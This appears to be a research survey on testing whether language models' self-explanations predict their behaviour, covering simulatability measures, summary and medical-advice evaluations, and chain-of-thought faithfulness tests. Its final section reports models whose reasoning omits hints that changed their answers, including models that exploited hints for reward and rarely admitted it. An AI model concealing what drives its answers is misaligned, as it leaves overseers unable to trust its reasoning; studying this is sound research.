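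Some researchers try to prevent the explanation from leaking the label by restricting what it contains. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) gives its observer only features of the input for this reason. A highlighted word such as "superb" can still hint at the label, though.

### Asking a related question

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer predicts its answers to other questions, called counterfactuals. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that, for religious reasons, people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't.

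To test an explanation, Chen and colleagues first have language models write several related questions. People then decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one, and questions without an implied answer drop out. Finally, the model under study answers the remaining questions, which gives two measures:

precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

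generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the remaining questions

If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6. Generality is higher when the six questions differ more from each other. The explanation "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

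Deciding what an explanation implies takes judgment even when the answer can only be yes or no. One model's explanation was that monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80, so a monkey wouldn't outlive a human. Some annotators thought this implied an answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others disagreed because it contains no information about turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues told annotators to follow the explanation wherever it applied and to use their own knowledge only to fill gaps. Agreement was still moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

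The test used two tasks. In StrategyQA, the model answers yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. In reward modelling, it judges which of two replies to a post people would prefer. Developers use such judgments to train other models. The explanations were either chains of thought, which the model writes before answering, or justifications, which it writes afterwards.

| Precision (%) | GPT-3.5, before answering | GPT-3.5, after answering | GPT-4, before answering | GPT-4, after answering |
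|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Choosing the preferred reply | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Writing the explanation first made no clear difference. On the second task, people agreed with each other so little (a kappa of 0.27) that the study used GPT-4 as the observer instead, which meant GPT-4 was also judging its own explanations.

As a check, Chen and colleagues had a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can distinguish bad explanations from better ones. But it is hard to judge how good 80% is, because nobody predicted the answers without seeing the explanations. The models answered 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so an observer who ignored the explanation and gave the right answer might have done nearly as well.

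Precision had almost no correlation with people's ratings of plausibility. Across four explanations for the same input, one from each pairing of model and method, the correlation was 0.012 (Pearson) or 0.021 (Spearman). Noise in the ratings can't explain this, since different raters' scores correlated at 0.388 and 0.376. Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to write explanations people like may not make the explanations more useful for predicting its behaviour.

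They left open-ended generation for later because it is unclear what would count as a correct guess. If a model explains that it puts the names of people and places in its summaries, a person could write a summary with all the right names that still looks nothing like the model's. They suggest showing the person the model's real summary among fakes that lack names and asking which is real. This turns the task back into multiple choice, and someone has to design fakes that differ from the real one in just the right way.

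### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add the missing comparison. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question, the answer that the model under study gave, and a related question. It predicts the answer to the related question once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is

Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

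If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, they remove a third of the errors, and NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. The same increase from 0.85 to 0.95 gives about 0.67. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues drew the related questions from real records instead of having a language model invent them. They took seven datasets, most of them standard tables of data, and turned the rows into short descriptions, each with a two-way question. In one, the description is of a man in his forties with chest pain, normal blood pressure and normal cholesterol, and the question is whether he has heart disease. The related question is about another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features. Using real patients avoids the medically impossible ones that changing features freely can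 produce, and the two-feature limit avoids distant cases, which would test the model's knowledge more than its explanation. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, is about whom a self-driving car should spare and needed a separate procedure.

The study used the resulting 7,000 pairs of questions to test 18 models with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table gives results for six of the models.

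| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

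Scores rose with size among the Qwen models, but Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score overall, 36.5%. The explanations the Qwen models wrote for the user helped predictors more than their chains of thought, which were over five times as long.

The last column shows the percentage of explanations after which all five predictors were wrong, which ranges from about 5% to 15% across models. In one case from Moral Machines, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking action. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The percentages can include cases the predictors would have gotten wrong even without the explanation, so some of these cases may simply have been hard to predict.

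The averages also hide large differences between datasets. NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%.

### How much the model knows about itself

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation of the answer, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

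| Model family | NSG with own explanation (%) | NSG with another model's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

A model's own explanation was better than the substitutes in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that an outsider lacks. The difference is statistically significant, but the substitutes provided about nine-tenths of the gain. The predictor therefore seems to benefit mostly from a reasonable case for the answer, which another model can write equally well.

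Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a change in the answer too often. When the model under study kept its answer, predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. The two strongest predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made this mistake least and gained only about 5 percentage points of accuracy from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. A difference remains after dividing by the room for improvement. The figures work out to an NSG of roughly a quarter for the two strongest and a third for the others, so NSG depends on the predictor as well as the explanation, though the two strongest worked on a smaller sample.

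No predictor can reach an NSG of 100% if the model answers inconsistently. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the same questions many times, then calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always picks the model's most common answer to each question. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible NSG was 77.8%, compared with the measured 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 91.0%, compared with 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore explains less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

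People may gain less from explanations than these predictors do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to variations on StrategyQA questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 0.614 to 0.634, an NSG of about 5%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of an explanation. The study was small, but a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy is a problem for anyone who relies on explanations to decide when to trust a model.

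The gain also depended on how the researchers varied the questions. People's accuracy rose by 6 points when the new question added background facts and fell by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote it. When language models made the predictions instead of people, the gains were much larger, about 31 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so they are a doubtful substitute for people in this test.

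### Where the formula needs a label

Mayne and colleagues write that extending NSG to free text "remains an open problem". Both accuracies in the formula count exact matches between the predicted answer and the real one. Exact matching is easy with "yes" and "no", but two summaries almost never match exactly, so an evaluator would need a scalarizer to compare them.

The 1 in the denominator is also a problem, because it is the right maximum only if a perfect prediction is possible. Suppose two summaries of the same article by the same model typically have a similarity of 0.70. A predictor whose summaries improve from 0.60 to 0.65 has then achieved half of the possible improvement, but the formula gives 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13. One could replace the 1 with the measured ceiling, but that ceiling differs between articles and has to be estimated from repeated samples.

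Other parts of the study rely on labels too. The comparison with other models' explanations requires two models to give the same answer, which is common with two options but very rare with summaries. The ideal predictor needs a most common answer, but a model that samples its text may never write the same summary twice. An earlier study of summaries and medical advice had to define a correct prediction differently.

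The results don't carry over very well even among tasks with fixed options. Mayne and colleagues tried NSG on BBQ, a set of three-option questions about social stereotypes, and had a language model write the related questions. Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. The subject and the way of making the related questions both changed, so it's unclear which caused the lower scores. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) also uses NSG and instructs the predictor to finish with the letter of an option.

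### Explanations short enough to check

Other researchers avoid the difficulty of free-text explanations by asking the model for something that works like a highlight. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use what they call self-consistency checks on three kinds of explanation:

- **Counterfactual:** the model edits the text so that its answer should change. For instance, it alters a résumé that it rejected until it would recommend the candidate.
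- **Importance:** the model lists the words without which it couldn't answer, and the evaluator blanks them out.
- **Redaction:** the model blanks out those words itself.

The evaluator gives each new text to the model in a fresh conversation. A counterfactual passes if the answer flips to the intended label. The other two pass if the model answers "unknown", which Madsen and colleagues added as an option for this purpose. All three checks need a label to compare. Because the checks can't verify further explanation, Madsen and colleagues instruct the model not to add any.

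The results depended on both the task and the model. On film reviews, counterfactuals were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, importance lists for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people have no reason to trust free-form explanations that nobody can check this way. The warning is fair, but Mayne and colleagues have since shown that such explanations carry some information about a model's behaviour. A model can also pass the checks without giving a helpful explanation, for example by redacting an entire review.

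*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) studies how well language models "explain their generations", according to its abstract, but its experiments cover three classification datasets. The explanations are lists of input words. The researchers mask those words and count how often the label flips.

Having a label to predict does not guarantee a usable test. Before any additional training, Llama 2 answered "entailment" (that the first sentence implies the second) for over 80% of the SNLI examples. Masking every word of the input never changed its answer, and masking only the words in an explanation changed it in about 2% of cases at most, whichever method was used to select them. The test could therefore hardly separate good explanations from bad ones. After Fayyaz and colleagues trained the model on the task, masking everything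 flipped 57% of its labels and the test became usable. They argue that low accuracy may explain some of the conflicting results in earlier studies. But the results after training describe a different model from the one people use, as they do with the retraining that Hase, Xie and Bansal used for erasure tests.

In the trained models, masking words chosen by gradient-based attribution flipped more labels than masking words the models named themselves. For Mistral on SNLI, the best attribution method flipped 50% of labels, random words flipped 27% and the model's own list flipped 16%. The model's own list may have done worse than random words because models sometimes listed too few words or words that weren't in the input, so the evaluator masked less text. Huang and Chan found a similar problem with attribution scores that keep different numbers of words.

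Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, go further and train on single-word explanations. For each input, they blank out one word at a time to find the word whose removal most lowers the probability of the model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then train the model to name the word, redact it, or replace it with one that should flip the answer.

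Training two versions of Tulu 2, a model based on Llama 2, on sentiment, SNLI and news topics usually raised the share of explanations that passed the test. On sentiment, the 13B version's share rose from 0.140 to 0.255 for naming the word, from 0.110 to 0.204 for redacting it and from 0.303 to 0.595 for replacing it. Exceptions included a fall from 0.243 to 0.192 for replacements on SNLI.

The one-word limit makes the training data easy to build but also limits how good an explanation can be. Even the words that Doi and colleagues selected for training flipped the sentiment label in only 34% of cases for the 7B version and 30% for the 13B version. In most of the other cases, the answer probably depended on several words or on redundant evidence, so no single word could pass the test, even if the model could accurately report what its answer depended on. After training, the 7B version reached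 30.0%, close to its 34% limit.

Some of the improvement carried over to longer explanations. When the models could list any number of words, the pass rate for the 13B version rose from 0.234 to 0.435 after training. But listing more words also makes a flip more likely. When Doi and colleagues compared explanations with the same number of words, the lists improved consistently but the redactions and rewritten sentences did not. Even the rewritten sentences were edits of the input that the evaluator could feed straight back to the model. Doi and colleagues did not test explanations that give reasons in ordinary prose, or tasks where the model answers in free text.

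## Predicting summaries and medical advice from a model's explanation

A reader who knows why a model answered "no" to one question can often predict its answer to a related one. When the model writes free text, the reader can only rule out some outputs. Suppose the explanation for a model's summary is that summaries should include the key event, and the next article covers the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics. The reader can infer that the new summary will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the summary's wording, length or other content.

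The Olympics example comes from Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. They kept precision and generality, the two measures that Chen and colleagues had used for yes-or-no questions, but had to redefine what counted as a correct prediction. They tested the revised measures on news summaries and on advice to people who describe a health problem.

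### From one answer to a set of answers

Write *M* for the model, *x*′ for a new input and *O* for all the texts the model could produce. After reading an explanation *e*, an observer expects the output for *x*′ to fall within some set *h*(*x*′), which is a part of *O*. The new input is simulatable, meaning usable for the test, if this set is much smaller than *O*. Then

precision = share of usable inputs for which *M*(*x*′) is in *h*(*x*′)

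If *O* contains only "yes" and "no", narrowing it leaves one answer, so precision means the same as before. For summaries, *h*(*x*′) might contain every text that mentions the ceremony, which is too many to list.

Limpijankit and colleagues therefore split the explanation into atomic units, small pieces of information that an annotator can mark as present or absent. They take *h*(*x*′) to be all outputs that contain every unit found in both the explanation and the new input. For the actual scoring they use two simpler rules:

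*x*′ is usable if every unit of *e* appears in *x*′

precision = number of units of *e* that appear in *M*(*x*′) / number of units of *e*

The second rule is more lenient than the definition it replaces. A summary with three of four expected units is outside the expected set, so it should count as a failure, but it scores 0.75. If every explanation had four units, an average precision of 0.81 could mean that 81% of the summaries contained all four and the rest contained none, or that only 24% contained all four and the rest contained three.

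Annotators look for units in the new input and the new output, and the formula replaces the observer's expectations, so nobody predicts anything in this procedure either.

### Four units from a kidney donation

One example in the researchers' prompts is an article about Zully Broussard, who gave a kidney to a stranger and set off transplants for six patients. The explanation for its summary recommends starting with the subject's key decision, then covering what made the event a success, the major outcomes and some aggregated statistics. That gives four units:

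- the subject's key decision or action
- factors that contributed to the event's success
- major outcomes
- aggregated statistics

Suppose the new article is about the eradication of one type of polio. It describes a decision to vaccinate every child, the volunteers who reached remote villages, the disappearance of the virus and the number of doses. The article contains all four units, so it is usable. The model's summary covers the decision, the volunteers and the disappearance of the virus but gives no figures, so precision is 3/4. If the article had contained no figures, it would have been unusable, even though it could still have been used to test the other three units.

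The results depend heavily on how strictly one matches the units. In the instructions for this step, the word "six" in the Broussard summary is enough to match the unit "aggregated statistics". Another summary in the instructions mentions the start of Major League Soccer's 20th season but gives no date. It gets no credit for the unit "milestone event and its date", even though it includes the event.

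Medical advice also requires sorting the explanation's units into two lists, one for details about the patient and one for suggestions. This is because a detail such as the patient's sneezing has no counterpart in the advice, whereas a key event in an article can reappear in its summary. A new question is usable if it contains all the patient details, and precision is the share of the suggestions that appear in the model's advice on that question.

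### Scores from people and from GPT-4 Turbo

In the human study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries and medical advice, explained them, split the explanations into units and generated three new inputs for each explanation. Six students from a Columbia University lab, three for each task, then checked which units were present. The plan was to cover 15 explanations for each combination of task and explanation type, but the students didn't finish the news part.

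A larger automatic study covered three models, and GPT-4 Turbo also did the checking. It started from 50 explanations and five new inputs for each.

| Precision | News, explained before | News, explained after | Medicine, explained before | Medicine, explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, checked by people | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
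| GPT-4, checked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, checked by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

"Before" and "after" refer to whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer.

Precision was higher for news summaries than for medical advice in every comparison except Llama's explanations written after its answers, which scored 0.66 on both tasks. It is less clear whether explaining first helps. In the automatic study, all three models did better on news when they explained first, and Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that explaining first suits a skill-based task. But in the human study, GPT-4 Turbo did better on news when it explained afterwards. The results have no margins of error, so some of these differences may be noise.

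To see whether a model could replace the students, the researchers compared its marks with theirs using Cohen's kappa. On news, pairs of students had an average kappa of 0.54, ranging from 0.35 to 0.71, and GPT-4 Turbo's average with the students was 0.61. On medicine, the average was 0.74 between students and 0.65 between GPT-4 Turbo and the students. GPT-4 Turbo therefore agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another on news, and somewhat less well on medicine.

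This is decent support for automating the last step, but it can't validate the earlier steps, because the annotators mark whatever units they receive. In one case, the explanation named heat-induced asthma as a possible cause, and GPT-4 Turbo listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as something the patient had reported. Two annotators could agree perfectly that this item is missing from a question, even though it should never have been on the list of symptoms.

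### The missing baseline

According to the abstract, explanations of summaries "do enable users to better predict LLM outputs". "Better" implies a comparison with prediction without the explanation, but Limpijankit and colleagues don't report one in the main text or appendices. A precision of 0.81 shows that most of the units appeared in the new summaries, but users might have expected them without the explanation.

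Many people would probably have expected these elements anyway. Units like "key event" or "major outcomes" describe what any competent news summary contains. The test articles were also written by GPT-4 Turbo, which was given the explanation and told to write articles whose summary one could "confidently guess" from it, so they were built around the elements that the annotators later looked for. Finally, the model being explained summarized each new article using the same prompt as before, with the same sample explanations and summaries. Those samples could push both the old explanation and the new summary towards the same elements, even if the explanation wasn't based on any information about how the model summarizes.

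*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models also tend to choose broadly similar content. It had 13 models summarize technical texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A fact kept in the 10-word version is presumably one the model gives high priority. Models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families. Someone who has seen a few of one model's summaries may therefore have a fair idea of what another model will include.

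Evidence from classification suggests that predictors can do surprisingly well without explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a classifier's labels from only the text, a description of the task and the class names. The classifier had got half of the test items wrong, so always giving the correct label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets the predictors scored above 0.7, so they anticipated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations usually made little difference.

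Limpijankit and colleagues ran one check, in which they gave the model its original explanation while it wrote the new output, and precision rose to 1.00. They conclude that the low medical scores reflect the model's failure to follow its own explanation rather than a fault in the test. The check does show that annotators find the units when the model follows the explanation, but this provides only an upper bound for the score, which also needs a lower bound.

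Accounting for a floor could reverse the ranking of the two tasks. Suppose someone who sees only the new article could list elements of which 75% appear in the summary. A precision of 0.81 would then be a gain of (0.81 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.24 on the scale of Normalized Simulatability Gain, which Mayne and colleagues use for labels. Medical suggestions are more specific and may be harder to guess. If the floor there were 20%, a precision of 0.51 would be a gain of (0.51 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or about 0.39. The medical explanations would then be more informative, despite their much lower precision. Both floors are invented, but the published results don't rule them out.

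The floor is hard to measure because without an explanation there are no units to count. An observer could read the new article and list as many things they expect in the summary as the explanation has units. Alternatively, researchers could take the units from an explanation of an unrelated article and count how many appear in the summary. If units like "key event" and "relevant quotes" match the summary equally well whichever article they came from, the explanation gives little information about that particular summary.

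### What a count of units leaves out

The advice in the Broussard explanation is to start with the key decision, but a summary that mentions the decision last gets the same score as one that starts with it. A unit also counts in full whether the summary covers it in two sentences or two words.

The score also ignores everything else in the output. Medical advice that includes all the expected suggestions and adds an unexpected operation would get a perfect score, although the operation would badly surprise anyone who relied on the explanation. Longer outputs have an advantage too. A usable news article contains every unit by definition, so a model that copied out the whole article as its "summary" would always have a precision of 1.

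The study of salience offers one way to measure emphasis, since its length limits force a model to choose what to include. The 13 models in the study also rated how important it was for a summary to answer various questions, such as what the main intervention in a medical trial was. These ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with what the models put in their summaries, at 0.33 on average and 0.56 for the best model, GPT-4o-mini. These correlations suggest that models know less about their own summaries than the precision of 0.81 does, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the ratings were for a type of document in general, not a particular summary.

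Explanations for news scored higher on generality than those for medicine, largely because of how the model was prompted. The scores were about 0.5 for news and 0.2 for medicine in the human study, and between 0.59 and 0.67 for news and around 0.2 for medicine in the automatic one. The news prompt told the model to keep its explanation abstract and warned that it would be "HEAVILY penalized if the explanation is too specific", while the medical prompt asked for an account of the particular patient's situation. Limpijankit and colleagues say they designed the prompts to bring out this contrast.

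### Two readings of the medical scores

Limpijankit and colleagues attribute the gap in precision to the kind of task. Summarizing is a skill, and a model can apply much the same approach to every article. Medical advice depends on knowledge stored in the model, and a small change in the question can call for a different answer. In their example, someone sometimes has chest pain during exercise, and the model's advice might be to exercise less intensely and warm up properly. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the advice might be to stop taking it.

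This is plausible, but the example also shows a weakness in the test. The second question counts as usable because it contains every detail of the first, and the new advice loses points for differing from the old. But the explanation of the first answer didn't imply that the same advice would hold for someone taking a stimulant, and a sensible reader would expect it to change.

The rival reading is that the test itself worked badly on medicine, and there is a lot of evidence for it.

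| | News | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 25 of 26 (96%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Usable new inputs, human study | 74 of 76 (97%) | 52 of 90 (58%) |

Of the 13 medical explanations that GPT-4 Turbo split incorrectly, eight had something missing, four had a wrong unit and one had both problems. These errors can affect precision. If the list lacks an important symptom, a question without that symptom can pass as usable, and the advice will be different. Limpijankit and colleagues could have compared precision for the 17 correctly split explanations with precision for the other 13 to help separate the two readings, but they report only averages.

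Most of the unusable medical questions contained between 40% and 80% of the patient details. The prompt may be partly responsible. It requires questions to contain the symptoms in the explanation, but one of its sample questions, about a constantly dripping nose, leaves out the frequent sneezing. In the automatic study, 55 to 122 of a possible 250 medical pairs were usable for each model and explanation type. For Claude, only 24 of the 50 explanations contributed to the medical scores. Usable questions are easier to generate for explanations with few patient details, so the scores probably come from the simpler cases.

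The figure of 74 out of 76 for news also looks too high. In a separate test with three new articles per explanation, only 18 of 30 were usable. A smaller problem is that the detailed counts in the appendix add up to 78 instead of 76.

Two tasks are too few to establish a difference between skill and knowledge, especially when they also differ in their prompts, scoring rules and the number of errors along the way. The medical scores are weak evidence about how well models can explain their advice.

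### Better units for medical text

*MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) found similar trouble in splitting up medical text to check facts. It compared two ways of splitting chatbot answers to patients into separate claims. FActScore, a method designed for biographies, produced 75 claims from three answers, and only 14 of them (18.7%) were valid. MedScore's own method, which uses instructions and examples written for medicine, produced 39 claims, of which 28 (71.8%) were valid. Three answers is a tiny sample. In one error, FActScore split a sentence advising that *if* certain tests were rare, a doctor might recommend a specialist. The resulting claims included "The tests are rare", which the sentence never asserted.

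An explanation of medical advice consists of conditions like this. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) keeps them together by grouping related clauses into "snippets", such as a lab value with its normal range or a diagnosis with the findings that support it. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets, about 62% of which combined several claims. Their groupings were similar, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.723, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance-level agreement. Among the kinds of merged text, fact-checking improved most for chains of causes and conditions.

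Snippets could also help with explanations. "Because the symptoms have lasted over three months, have an endoscopy" would be one snippet, and an evaluator could test it on any question in which the symptoms had lasted that long, even if the question lacked some unrelated detail. Iqbal and colleagues tested snippets only for fact-checking, so we don't yet know whether they would raise the precision of medical explanations.

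### Adding a baseline to free-text answers

Two studies from 2026 compare predictions about a model's free-text answers with and without an explanation. Both make the comparison manageable by restricting what the predictor has to get right.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses questions with short answers. A model answers one question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini predicts the model's answer to another question about the same passage. Exact matching still works reasonably well because the answer is usually a few words from the passage or a statement that the passage doesn't answer the question. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exact matches.

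| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most important sentence, chosen by MExGen | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most important word or short phrase, chosen by MExGen | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the sentence that MExGen scored highest helped the predictor much more than the explanation the model wrote after answering. The reasoning the model wrote before answering helped most, but much of its value was not specific to that model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama's answers and 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers. Leakage may also contribute. In one published example, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning states that the passage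 doesn't mention such an office. Hong and Roth leave open whether their results extend to summarization and other open-ended tasks.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, allow long answers to ordinary user prompts but ask a predictor a yes-or-no question about them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code and gave the wrong range for a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. The predictor sees the original conversation and judges whether such an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by 15 or less. Sampling 30 responses also keeps random variation from being mistaken for an effect.

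Karvonen and colleagues gave five predictors, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, explanations that Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B produced of their own behaviour. None predicted better with the explanation than with the conversation alone. Training the Qwen models on explanations backed by experiments helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models described effects confidently but often incorrectly.

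This contrasts with the gains that Mayne and colleagues found for every model they tested. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues asked for two-way decisions about structured records. The choice of cases probably matters too, because Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, often mistakes, and a model that doesn't detect its mistake is unlikely to explain it well. An ordinary news summary should be easier to explain, but it is also easier to predict without an explanation.

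## Testing chains of thought with multiple-choice questions

Measures such as Normalized Simulatability Gain test whether an explanation helps an observer predict a model's other answers. Other tests check whether a model's chain of thought led to its answer. Researchers change the question, the reasoning or the model and see how the output changes. The reasoning is free text, but the answer is usually one of a few lettered options.

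One question in OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, asks for a good strategy to improve health. The options are a high-risk lifestyle, restaurant food, a business trip and a spa trip. Suppose a model reasons that rest is good for health and picks the spa trip.

| Test | What the researcher does | What should happen if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Adds a remark that a professor favours the business trip | If the model switches to the business trip, its reasoning mentions the professor |
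| Corruption | Cuts the reasoning short or puts a mistake in it | The answer changes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget that rest is good for health | The answer changes, even when the model answers without reasoning |

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added cues such as an authority figure's suggested answer, or examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their reasoning.

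In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

The score is simple:

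faithfulness rate = answers that switched to the hinted option with reasoning that acknowledges the hint / all answers that switched to the hinted option

Answer options help most with the denominator, the number of cases where the hint changed the answer. If a model switches from "spa trip" to "business trip" after a hint that a professor favors "business trip", the hint probably caused the switch. A hint about a summary, such as "the editor thinks the vote matters most", might lead the model to add a sentence about the vote, mention the vote earlier or change nothing, but running the model again could also produce any of these results. Even with options, some switches happen by chance, because a model that is unsure between two answers may pick the hinted one anyway.

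Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking passages but in only about 28.6% of the answers that followed.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) argues that reasoning that leaves out a hint may still have shaped the answer. It takes cases that fail the hint test, replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots and asks the model for the answer again. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful by this second standard. In the business trip example, the hint about the professor may have prompted the model to look for arguments in favour of a trip, and those arguments may then have decided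 the answer. An overseer would still want to know about the professor.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

The second kind of test also dates from 2023. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, worked with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They drew 100 chains of thought for each question, which averaged four sentences, and interfered with them in four ways:

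- **Early answering:** cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
- **Adding mistakes:** replace one sentence with a wrong version and let the model continue from there.
- **Paraphrasing:** reword the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue.
- **Filler tokens:** replace the reasoning with rows of dots.

For early answering, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the reasoning it had seen. The score is the area over this curve. It is 0 if the model gives its original answer from the start, which would suggest that the reasoning came after the decision. They scored the added mistakes similarly.

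| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Early answering | Adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the reasoning mattered least on tasks the model could already do without it, and their tests on models of different sizes support this explanation. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely affected it, so the benefit of reasoning probably didn't come from extra computing time or from a code hidden in the wording.

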